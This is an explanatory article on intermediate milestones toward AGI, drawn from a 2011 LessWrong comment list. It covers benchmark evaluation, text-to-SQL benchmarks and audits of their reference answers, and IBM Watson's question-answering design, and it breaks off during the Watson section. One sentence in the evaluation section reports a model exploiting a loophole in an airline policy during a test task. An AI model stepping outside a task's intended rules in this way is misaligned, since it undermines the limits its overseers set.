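# Intermediate milestones toward AGI: language queries, question answering, module selection and skill learning as evidence of progress

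## A list of eleven milestones from 2011

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. Narrow AI does one job or a few closely related ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive often look decades ahead, and nobody can fully score one until its date has passed. Milestones allow an earlier check. They are capabilities short of AGI, such as answering questions asked in ordinary English, whose arrival people can verify and take as evidence of progress.

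One list of such milestones comes from the comments on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, which Luke Muehlhauser, under the username lukeprog, published on 22 November 2011 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. In an intelligence explosion, intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones, so that machine intelligence rises very fast. Muehlhauser was collecting objections to the claims that such an explosion is plausible, that it is likely within the next 150 years, and that it would have a massive impact on civilization.

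A commenter named Shmi criticized the 150-year claim, writing that a prediction several decades ahead with "no clear milestones along the way is equivalent to a wild guess". Shmi offered weather control as a parallel, taken from an article about failed predictions that described a 1966 radio documentary on life in the year 2000. According to the article, the documentary's guests expected people to work only a day or two a week and thought so much leisure would create a demand for good weather. Shmi added that weather control was arguably an easier problem than AGI.

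The original broadcast was more cautious than that. In the transcript published in Gizmodo's *Weather Control of 2000 A.D. (1966)*, the speaker expects that by 2000 people will "start to work seriously" on reducing lightning and will have some estimate of whether they can control tornadoes. The speaker expects no large-scale attempts by then because of the political difficulties. Because this is mostly a forecast of research effort, it is hard to say whether it failed. That weakens the parallel as an example of a failed prediction, but it shows how hard it is to score a forecast that names no definite result.

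### The eleven items

Another commenter, magfrump, thought the parallel was poor for a different reason: the weather prediction assumed a shorter working week, and social structures change slowly, whereas AI research needs no such assumption. Magfrump's main answer was a list of eleven things that would make AGI seem nearer, given here in their original order with magfrump's own examples and verdicts.

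1. AI that produces original, valuable work. Magfrump gave automated proof systems as an example, and believed that some computer-generated music "isn't awful".
2. Parsing natural language queries, which means working out what a question in ordinary language asks for. Magfrump called Watson, the IBM system that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* that February, a huge accomplishment in this direction.
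3. Systems that call different subroutines as appropriate. A subroutine, or module, is a separate piece of software with a defined job that a larger system can call. Magfrump was sure that any operating system already did this.
4. Automated search for a new subroutine. The owner of a new iPhone asks it to start a game of Words With Friends with Danny, and the phone downloads the game and finds Danny's profile. Magfrump doubted that this existed yet but thought it "realistic soon".
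5. Emulation of living beings, meaning a computation that behaves exactly like an animal. The first would be *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm, and more complex animals would follow.
6. AI that can learn "practical" skills. The example was AIXI learning chess against itself. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, which no real computer could run in full.
7. Robots that accomplish practical tasks such as crossing all kinds of terrain and handling things finely. Verdict: "existent".
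8. AI that can learn novel skills. The example was AIXI again, this time learning chess from inside a "chess environment", with nobody explaining the rules.
9. Good emulation or reverse engineering of software interfaces. Magfrump pointed to WINE, a program that lets Windows software run on other operating systems, and especially wanted theoretical results about reverse engineering.
10. Programs that fix bugs automatically. Magfrump did not program enough to know how good the existing tools were.
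11. Chatbots that win Turing tests, in which a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell machine from human. Magfrump recalled competitions in which the humans did not always shut out the chatbots.

Magfrump thought that many of these milestones had been reached in the previous decade and very few before it, and that the rest ranged from close to far away but achievable. Magfrump added that there were certainly more milestones, probably technical ones that took more expertise to judge. The list is one commenter's, and it is useful mainly because it is dated and covers a wide range of abilities.

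### The claim behind the list

Shmi was not persuaded, and guessed that AGI would come from unrelated pieces of technology suddenly fitting together in a form nobody had foreseen. Magfrump agreed about the pieces, but argued that any AGI must be able to do what a chatbot or a language parser does, so anyone who predicts AGI within some period should expect its components within the same period. Magfrump argued that this expectation separates such a prediction from a wild guess.

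Probability makes the claim precise. If AGI requires some component *C*, then every future that contains AGI by a date *T* also contains *C* by that date, so

P(AGI by *T*) ≤ P(*C* by *T*).

To be consistent, a forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040 must give every necessary component at least a 50% chance by then. Anyone who gives one component only a 20% chance should lower the AGI forecast to 20% or less. The inequality does not constrain how long before AGI the components arrive. They could all arrive in the final year before AGI, which is close to what Shmi expected, and they would then give little warning.

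The inequality covers only items on the list that really are components. Understanding questions looks like one, though the commenter orthonormal disputed this and magfrump conceded that language was not strictly necessary. Emulating a worm looks more like a separate scientific project, because a system could do every intellectual task a human can and still lack the biological data for it. Such an item could at most be an indirect sign that the field is advancing.

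### Different definitions of AGI

How far away AGI is depends partly on what counts as AGI, and the definitions have never quite agreed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost any work that otherwise needs human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term again, independently, in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book's definition was slightly different and included the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was created. Magfrump's eighth item, chess without the rules, is a small version of that requirement.

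*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives a demanding definition of AGI as a system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten domains, adapts tests that psychologists use on people, and combines the results into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. OpenAI and its rivals have since released much stronger models, but the pattern behind these scores is informative. The models did well on tasks that required knowledge and very badly at storing new memories over the long term.

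Burnell and colleagues also use ten abilities, though not the same ten, and propose comparing each AI system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match nearly anyone in it. The same system could therefore count as AGI under a lenient definition but fall well short of a strict one. Because abilities are so uneven, a system can reach one of magfrump's milestones and still be weak at the others.

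### Which items came with a test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test AI systems, defines a good task as one where two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether a system passed. By that rule, the phone request is the best item on magfrump's list, because it specifies both what the user says and what should happen. The guide also distinguishes an agent's report from the actual outcome. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the test is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The phone request is easy to check in the same way, by seeing whether Danny has a game waiting.

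The two chess items come close, since the rules of chess are exact and strength is measurable, but magfrump did not say how well the system should play. The Turing test item lacks details that affect the test's difficulty, such as how long the conversations last and how many judges the chatbot has to fool. The phrase "exactly like" a worm leaves open which behaviours to compare, and how closely.

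The others are vaguer. Experts could disagree about whether a piece of music is valuable or an emulation is good. "Automated bug fixing" could mean fixing one trivial bug or most of the bugs in a large program, and magfrump listed a system that was good at language queries without saying how good it had to be. Magfrump thought subroutine calling and robotics already existed in 2011, so only a harder version of either could count as progress after that.

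Researchers usually deal with this vagueness by building a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. "Parses language queries" then becomes "answers 80% of these questions correctly", and anyone can compare this year's system with last year's. But if the questions leak into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory. A fixed scoring rule can also mark down a good answer. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for.

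Chance also matters, because the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If a system succeeds 75% of the time and tries three times, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.25³) and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times (0.75³). Whether it has reached a milestone depends on whether the milestone requires one success or reliable success, which magfrump's list does not specify.

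### Language models, agents and harnesses

Most systems researchers would now try on these items are built around large language models, which the 2011 list does not mention. A language model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong.

Bengio and colleagues describe two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This gives the model broad knowledge but does not yet make it a useful assistant. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by training it on selected examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward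 can be based on human preferences or, for mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers have used such checks to train models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Because developers can train directly for capabilities that a computer can check, the milestones with clear tests had a good chance of being reached early.

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. A model running in such a loop is an agent, or as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it in a formula, an agentic model is a model plus a harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

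1. The harness combines the user's request with instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of this to the model as text.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, for instance a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends the whole thing back to the model.
4. The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no more tool calls.

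The text grows with every pass, and a model can take in only a limited amount at once, so the harness also has to condense the record from time to time. Bengio and colleagues call this surrounding software "scaffolding". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how people in the field mix such terms together or rename them within months.

The harness makes it harder to say what has reached a milestone. If an agent finds and installs a game on request, some of the credit belongs to the model and some to the software that let it search and install. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model alone to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people use and its parts are often impossible to separate. They also want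 the human participants in any comparison to have the same tools.

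## Turning a question in ordinary language into a query a computer can run

The second item on magfrump's list, parsing natural language queries, can mean two things. Grammatical parsing identifies which words in a sentence form phrases and which phrases modify others. Semantic parsing translates a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can execute, such as a database query. Even a perfect grammatical parse of a question doesn't show which database table holds the answer, and modern language models translate questions without producing a grammatical parse. Most of the useful evidence about this milestone therefore comes from semantic parsing.

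### Grammatical parsing

The sentence "Anna filmed drivers with phones" can mean that Anna used phones to film the drivers or that the drivers had phones. Both readings are grammatical, and each has its own parse tree. In the notation below, S is a sentence, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase and PP a prepositional phrase.

```
Anna used phones:
(S (NP Anna) (VP (VP filmed (NP drivers)) (PP with (NP phones))))

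The drivers had phones:
(S (NP Anna) (VP filmed (NP (NP drivers) (PP with (NP phones)))))
```

A long sentence can have thousands of possible trees, so a parser needs a way to choose. A probabilistic grammar gives each rule a probability, which researchers estimate by counting how often the rule occurs in trees that people have drawn by hand. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules. Suppose that 70% of verb phrases consist of a verb and a noun phrase, and 30% of a smaller verb phrase and a prepositional phrase. Suppose also that 20% of noun phrases consist of a smaller noun phrase and a prepositional phrase. The two trees have everything else in common, so only these rules matter:

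- Anna used phones: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21
- The drivers had phones: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

The parser picks the reading in which Anna used phones. To find the best tree without listing them all, it can use the CKY algorithm, which takes its name from John Cocke, Tadao Kasami and Daniel Younger. CKY fills in a table, or chart, with one cell for every run of neighbouring words. It starts with single words and moves on to longer and longer runs. For each run, it tries every place to split the run in two and every rule that could join the halves, and for each type of phrase it keeps only the likeliest result:

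best(A, *i*, *j*) = max over *k* and rules A → B C of P(A → B C) × best(B, *i*, *k*) × best(C, *k*, *j*)

*i* and *j* mark the ends of the run, *k* marks where it splits, and A, B and C are types of phrase. In the example, "filmed drivers with phones" can split after "filmed" or after "drivers". CKY compares the two products and keeps the larger. The cell for the whole sentence then holds the probability of the best tree, and the parser traces its choices back to recover that tree. The number of possible trees can grow exponentially with the sentence's length, but CKY's running time grows only with the cube of the length.

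The rules of this small grammar ignore what words mean, so they would give "Anna filmed drivers with moustaches" the same structure, implying that Anna used moustaches to film the drivers. Parsers of the late 1990s did better partly because they tied the probabilities to particular words.

Researchers measured the improvement on the Penn Treebank, a collection that includes about a million words of *Wall Street Journal* text with hand-checked trees. The usual score, F1, combines precision (the share of the parser's phrases that also appear in the reference tree) with recall (the share of the reference tree's phrases that the parser found):

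F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the drivers had the phones, the parser above made one mistake. Each tree has four phrases of two or more words, and three of them match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 75%.

Michael Collins's 1997 parser scored about 88% on the Treebank, and by 2011 the best parsers were a little above 90%. Grammatical parsing was therefore already quite good when magfrump wrote the list, and IBM's Watson used a grammatical parser on its questions. In 2018 Nikita Kitaev and Dan Klein reached about 95% with a neural parser that used word representations from a pretrained language model. But one misplaced phrase in a long sentence lowers F1 only slightly and can still change what the sentence means.

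### From a question to SQL

SQL is the standard language for querying relational databases, which keep their data in tables. Researchers call the translation of questions into it text-to-SQL. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, discuss an example from a motor-racing database. The question, slightly shortened, is which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest third lap. A system can get from there to an answer in five steps:

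1. It matches words to tables and columns, which researchers call schema linking. Laps and times are columns in a table named lapTimes. "French Grand Prix" is a value in the name column of another table, races.
2. It chooses a join. The lapTimes table identifies each race only by a number, so the query has to connect the two tables through that number.
3. It adds filters, which keep only the French Grand Prix and only lap 3.
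4. It turns "slowest" into an instruction to sort the times from highest to lowest and keep the first.
5. The database executes the query and returns the driver's identification number.

```
SELECT lapTimes.driverId
FROM lapTimes JOIN races ON lapTimes.raceId = races.raceId
WHERE races.name = 'French Grand Prix' AND lapTimes.lap = 3
ORDER BY lapTimes.time DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, state the task formally. Given a question *q* and a schema *S*, meaning the description of the tables and columns, the system should produce the likeliest query:

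Q̂ = argmax over *Q* of Pr(*Q* | *q*, *S*)

The query must be valid SQL and its result must match what the person wanted. The second requirement causes most of the trouble. A column called "name" might hold the names of actors or of directors. "Last week" has to become a range of dates. "How many did they order?" makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous question.

### From LUNAR to BIRD

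In the early 1970s William Woods and colleagues built LUNAR, which could answer some questions that geologists asked in English about the chemical composition of the Apollo moon rocks. It relied on a grammar and translation rules written by hand. Systems like this worked within a narrow subject, but each new database needed new rules.

GeoQuery, from the 1990s, supported a different approach, in which a program learned the translation from examples. It has about 880 questions on US geography, originally paired with queries in the programming language Prolog. All the questions concern one small database, so a program could do well by learning patterns specific to it. Spider, from 2018, made this much harder. According to Dave and colleagues, it has 10,181 questions over 200 databases in 138 subject areas, and it tests systems on databases that were not in their training data.

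BIRD followed in 2023 with larger and messier data. The project's web page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, describes 12,751 pairs of questions and queries over 95 databases totaling 33.4 gigabytes. Many values keep the untidy formats of the original sources. Some questions also depend on outside knowledge, so BIRD supplies hints, for example that a certain kind of loan requires the account holder to be the owner. In May 2024 an IBM system scored 67.86% with the hints and 57.13% without them. Scores with hints indicate how well a system would do at a real company only if somebody there writes such hints.

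The main measure on BIRD is execution accuracy. The tester runs the system's query and a reference query, which a human annotator wrote, on the same database and compares the results:

execution accuracy = questions on which the two results match / all questions

Judging a query by the result it returns is fairer than comparing its text with a reference query, since there are often many correct ways to write one. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) explains two ways this method can still give the wrong score. A wrong query may happen to return the right result, which inflates the score. And if the reference query is itself wrong, a correct query is marked wrong.

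The motor-racing query shows how an accidental match can happen. It is BIRD's own reference query in slightly different notation, and it is faulty because the time column holds text, which the database sorts character by character. An 11-minute lap ranks as faster than a 2-minute lap because "1" comes before "2". BIRD's data contained no lap that exposed the fault, so the query gave a wrong answer only after Jin and Zhu added an invented driver with an 11-minute lap.

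Such accidents are common. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) found that comparing results let through 32.8% of incorrect queries on average.

### Language models without parse trees

A language model receives the question and the schema as text and writes the query piece by piece, without needing to parse the question first. Many systems add stages that narrow thousands of columns down to a few candidates, generate several queries, repair those that fail to run, and choose one by vote. None of these stages has to produce a grammatical tree. The same method works for other formal outputs, such as tool calls.

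It is still possible that the model represents grammar internally. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning of Stanford University tested this with what they called a structural probe. Inside a language model, a list of numbers, or vector, represents each word in its context. Hewitt and Manning took a kind of parse tree that links each word to the word it depends on, and counted the links on the path between every pair of words. They then looked for a single matrix *B* that made distances between the vectors match distances in the tree:

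‖*B*(h*ᵢ* − h*ⱼ*)‖² ≈ number of links between word *i* and word *j*

Here h*ᵢ* and h*ⱼ* are the vectors of the two words. On sentences it had not seen, the probe recovered roughly 80% of the links from the vectors of BERT, a Google language model, and about 60% from those of a comparison network whose main layers had random weights. BERT had therefore learned a good deal of grammatical structure from unannotated text. The experiment does not establish that BERT uses this structure in other tasks, because a probe can find information that does not affect the model's output.

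Another approach is to ask the model for the analysis outright. In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) prompted language models to draw syntactic trees and work out rules about speech sounds. They later extended the study to newer models, and OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, did far better than the others. The researchers speculate that those steps explain the difference. Drawing trees is a separate ability from understanding questions, since most fluent speakers could not draw a syntactic tree of their own sentences.

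### Scores in 2026

Progress on BIRD has been fast. The project's leaderboard lists scores of 36.47% for OpenAI's Codex in February 2023, 54.89% for GPT-4 that July, and 71.83% a year later for a system built on GPT-4o. *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on the leaderboard had reached 82% by late August 2026. The human score, from data engineers and database students, is 92.96%.

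The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports that Google's Gemini-SQL2, which builds on Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.04% on BIRD in June 2026 and took first place. Both claims come from Google, which had not yet published a paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% in the same comparison. However, Dave and colleagues list a higher published score of 81.67% for a system called Agentar-Scale-SQL. Google probably meant first place among single models. Google Cloud had earlier announced a score of 76.13% on BIRD's track for single trained models, which restricts the extra software allowed around the model. Agentar-Scale-SQL uses several stages of such software.

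Zhu, Choi and two colleagues have reported human-level scores on corrected questions. They trained the open model Kimi-K2.6 by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct queries. Before training, they checked 2,500 of BIRD's training examples and found that 61% needed correction. They also changed the reward to catch wrong queries that return the right result, and to encourage the model to use the hints, which it had tended to ignore.

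The test used 498 BIRD questions with corrected reference queries. The trained model scored 91.4% when it wrote one query per question, and 93.0% when it wrote 16 and chose one from the group with the most common result. After the experts had also corrected the questions and hints, the scores rose to 93.8% and 94.2%. Two leading general models of that summer, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, scored in the mid-80s.

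The comparison with people is loose because the human score comes from BIRD's hidden test set, so the people and the model answered different questions. The gap between 93.0% and 92.96% is smaller than a single question out of 498, so the result is a tie at best. Members of the same research group produced both the corrected test and the model that did best on it. Still, if these results are roughly right, there is no longer a large gap between machines and database professionals on this kind of question.

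Spider 2.0, the successor to Spider, has harder tasks from business settings. Its databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and a solution may run to more than 100 lines of SQL. According to the benchmark's home page, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, o1-preview solved 17.1% of the tasks and GPT-4o solved 10.1%, compared with GPT-4o's 86.6% on the original Spider. In May 2026, the two best scores on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions that tests only the text-to-SQL part, were 90.31% and 86.28%.

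That figure should also be read with caution, because XLANG Lab has published the expected answers so that teams can test their own systems. A team can therefore adjust its system until its outputs match those answers, even where they are wrong. The leaderboard alone cannot show how often this has happened.

### An audit of the reference answers

Jin and Zhu, with two colleagues, checked how often the reference answers are wrong. They examined 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of the part of BIRD that developers use for their own tests, and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose reference queries were public. The audit had three stages:

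1. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 examined each question. It ran queries of its own against the database to test the reference query, and wrote a report on any problem it found.
2. Two of the researchers independently checked every item the agent had flagged. When they disagreed, all four discussed it. On BIRD they confirmed 228 of the agent's 274 reports, and on Spider 2.0-Snow 70 of 79.
3. The researchers searched other questions on the same databases for the same kinds of mistake. For BIRD they also added errors that experts at Arcwise, a data company, had found earlier.

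The final count was 263 faulty items in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and 76 in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%). Some items had more than one type of error. Arcwise had found faults in only 32.3% of the BIRD questions.

| Type of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not follow the logic of the question | 77 | 37 | The query includes boundary values that the question excludes |
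| The query misreads the database | 152 | 44 | A query about schools also picks up school districts |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 | "Grades 1 through 12" includes kindergarten |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | Two tables contain a diagnosis, and the question does not specify which |

Despite these error rates, the share of reference queries that return a wrong result may be half or less. An ambiguous question counts as an error even if the reference query is one reasonable reading of it, and a faulty query can return the right result by luck, as in the motor-racing case. Whether a question is ambiguous is also partly a matter of judgement. But the audit may have missed some errors, because nobody rechecked every item the agent had passed. The Spider 2.0-Snow figure is for the reference queries of August 2025, which the benchmark's makers updated that October.

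To see how much the errors matter, Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They then tested every open-source system on the BIRD leaderboard that they could reproduce, 16 in all, on the original and corrected versions. Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and rose from seventh place to a tie for first, while SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. The system in second place dropped to eleventh.

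CHESS gained a point on each of 12 questions after the researchers corrected only the reference query. In 11 of those cases, its query had been correct all along but was marked wrong because the reference was faulty. SFT CodeS-15B lost two points because, like the human annotator, it had not removed duplicates before counting, an error the original benchmark had scored as correct.

Jin and Zhu measure the effect on the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, which suggests that the sample was representative. The rankings on those 100 questions before and after correction correlated at only 0.32.

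With just 16 systems, the value of 0.32 is imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with either no relationship between the two rankings or a fairly strong one. Either way, a difference of a few places on the old leaderboard was poor evidence that one system was better than another.

### How far the milestone has been reached

The audit casts much more doubt on the rankings than on the case for progress. On average, the corrections changed 16.4 of the 100 answers from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, a net gain of 8.4 points. The best score on BIRD has risen by about 45 points since early 2023, far more than errors of this size could explain. For most systems, the errors had also made the scores too low. Alrashed and colleagues found the same tendency when they examined apparent failures on three benchmarks, including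 BIRD and Spider. Faulty reference answers caused more than two-thirds of them.

Computers have reached this milestone if the test is whether they can take a clear English question about an unfamiliar database and usually return the right answer. Companies already sell this ability as an ordinary product. For example, Google Cloud has made Conversational Analytics generally available in BigQuery, its data warehouse, so that customers can ask questions about their data in plain language.

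A stricter test would include unclear questions. An expert can ask what the person meant, but a standard benchmark makes the system guess. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, 2026) describes a version of BIRD in which the system has to interact to complete its tasks. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in one setting and 17.00% in the other. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are probably out of date, but they show that a model can write good SQL and still be bad at finding out what somebody wants.

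The stricter test should also consider how much harm mistakes can do. Users know something is wrong when a query fails to run, but they may act on a plausible but incorrect number if it does run. Alrashed and colleagues tried to catch such cases with a separate check. In one version, a fresh copy of a language model translates the SQL back into English and compares the result with the original question. In another, the checker creates a small database and tests whether the query gives the right answer on it. The checks caught 64% of a leading system's errors, so the system could decline to answer in those cases.

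## How IBM's Watson answered questions

A clue on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* can be about almost anything, and the answer may be in an encyclopedia, a novel or an old newspaper, whereas the answer to a question about a database is in a known set of tables. The first of three players to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score and a wrong answer subtracts it, so a good player needs to know when not to buzz.

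IBM built Watson, magfrump's example of progress on language queries, to handle both problems. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes its software, DeepQA. The software proposes many possible answers to a clue, gathers evidence about each, and uses machine learning to turn that evidence into an estimated probability that the answer is right. The paper calls this estimate the system's confidence.

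### From a clue to a confidence

One of their examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The answer is Richard Nixon.

DeepQA begins by analyzing the question. It parses the sentence, picks out names and dates, and looks for the focus, the part of the clue that the answer would replace. Here the focus is "He", and replacing it with "Nixon" produces a statement that other texts can support or contradict. DeepQA also looks for a word that gives the type of answer. "He" indicates only a male person, whereas the word "country" in "Chile shares its longest land border with this country" is more specific. About 12% of clues specify no type, or use only a word such as "it" or "this". IBM found 2,500 different types in a sample of 20,000 clues. The 200 most common covered less than half the sample, so special rules for only those types would have missed more than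 half the clues.

The analysis also looks for relations. A clue about the states on Florida's northern border contains the relation borders(Florida, ?x, north), which a computer can look up in a database. Extracting such relations is called semantic parsing. Watson could find the answer by lookup for fewer than 2% of clues, because *Jeopardy!* used too many different relations and its writers worded them in too many ways.

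Unlike the Nixon clue, some clues have to be broken into parts, which IBM called decomposition. For a clue about which of the four countries without US diplomatic relations was farthest north, DeepQA could first identify the four (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) and then pick the northernmost.

DeepQA then runs its primary search, sending several queries to several search engines and databases, all stored locally because Watson had no internet connection during play. From the results it extracts several hundred possible answers, or candidates, such as article titles and names in passages. If the correct answer is not among them, no later step can recover it. IBM tuned the search until the top 250 candidates included the correct answer for about 85% of clues.

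Scoring every candidate answer in detail would take too long, so Watson first runs quick tests, such as whether a candidate is likely to be the right type of thing. About 100 candidates pass. IBM called this soft filtering because the others skip the detailed scoring but stay in the final ranking.

DeepQA then runs a new search for each surviving candidate, using the words of the clue plus the candidate itself. For Nixon, one result is the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Different scorers compare this passage with the clue:

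- One counts the words they share and gives rare words more weight. The usual weight for a word *w* is log(*N* / *n*), where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* is the number that contain *w*.
- Another looks for the longest similar stretches of text, here the date. It uses the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare DNA sequences.
- A third compares who did what to whom. The clue asks for the person who received the pardon, and in the passage that is Nixon.

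Gerald Ford, who granted the pardon, would do about as well as Nixon on the first two scorers because his name is in the same sentence, so only the third scorer distinguishes between them.

Watson had about 50 scorers, which also covered geography, dates and the reliability of sources. For the Chile clue, simple search scores favoured Bolivia, because the news had often covered its border dispute with Chile. Evidence from geography and from more reliable sources favoured Argentina, the correct answer. Watson also scored how well each candidate matched the type of answer required. Ferrucci's (2010) slide presentation *Building Watson*, which has the same title as the article, discusses a clue about the liquid around a cell's nucleus. Plasma scored 0.7 for being a liquid, while cytoplasm, the correct answer, scored 0.2. A passage that called cytoplasm a fluid could help correct this, because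 the system had learned from text that fluids are liquids.

The last stage merges different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and then ranks what is left. IBM ran the system on thousands of old clues with known answers to learn how much each score should count. The basic method was logistic regression:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …))

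Each *s* is a score, each *w* is the weight the system has learned for it, and *b* is a constant. Suppose there are only three scorers, with weights of 1, 1 and 4, and *b* is −4. If Nixon scores 0.9 on all three, the sum is 1.4 and the confidence is 80%. If Ford scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is −1.8 and the confidence is 14%. The real system combined far more scores in several stages, and trained separate models for different classes of question.

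All this took about two hours per clue on a single processor. Because Watson could score the candidate answers in parallel, IBM spread the work over 2,880 processor cores and cut the time to between two and six seconds.

*Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, an IBM report by Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013), states that the final version answered 71.1% of 3,508 previously unseen clues correctly when it had to answer every one, compared with 50.0% without any of the evidence scorers. Removing any single scorer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the others covered most of what it did. The improvement from 50% to 71% came from combining many weak and overlapping sources of evidence, and it took a team of about two dozen researchers less than four years and more than 500,000 lines of code.

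### Precision against percentage answered

Accuracy on every clue is not the best measure for a game in which players can stay silent. IBM used two numbers instead:

precision = correct answers / answers given

percentage answered = answers given / all clues

The system answers a question when its confidence is above some threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of answers and, if the confidence estimates are reliable, increases precision. Plotting precision against the percentage of questions answered for every possible threshold produces a curve. At its right-hand end, the system answers every question, so precision equals ordinary accuracy.

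Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate why confidence estimates matter with two imaginary systems that both get 40% of all clues right. One has perfect confidence estimates, so it ranks every clue it gets right above every clue it gets wrong. If it answers only the 50% of clues it is most confident about, those include all its correct answers, and its precision is 40/50, or 80%. The other system's confidence estimates are meaningless, so its precision is 40% wherever it sets the threshold, and its curve is a flat line. On *Jeopardy!* the first system would be a useful player, but the second would lose money.

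The table compares IBM's systems with people, using figures from Ferrucci and colleagues and, in the last row, from Brown and colleagues.

| System or player | Clues answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, IBM's earlier system, on its most confident clues | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT on all clues | 100% | 13% |
| IBM's target, within 3 seconds per clue | about 70% | over 80% |
| DeepQA at the end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
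| DeepQA in 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical winners of the show | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, average over 74 straight wins in 2004 | 62% | 92% |
| Final Watson on all clues | 100% | 71.1% |

PIQUANT was among the best question-answering systems of its time, and four people had worked on it for six years. IBM spent only four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!*, so its 13% score probably understates what it could have done with more work. Even so, the gap between PIQUANT and Watson is very large, and IBM measured Watson on clues its developers had not seen, which makes the comparison better evidence of progress than a televised match.

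The human rows are not directly comparable with the others because people could answer only the clues they buzzed in on first, while IBM's tests let the software answer any clue. So Jennings must have wanted to answer more than 62% of the clues.

During a game, Watson also had to choose a confidence threshold for answering. If a clue is worth *D* dollars and the confidence is *c*, the average gain from answering is *cD* − (1 − *c*)*D* = (2*c* − 1)*D*, which is positive when *c* is above 50%. That calculation ignores the opponents and the score. In *Watson's Lead Developer*, a report on a talk by project leader David Ferrucci, Gianchandani (2011) explains that Watson raised its threshold when ahead and lowered it when it was behind and needed to take risks.

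### Toronto and Ramadan

Watson's best-known mistake came on the final clue of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Watson answered Toronto, but the correct answer was Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway.

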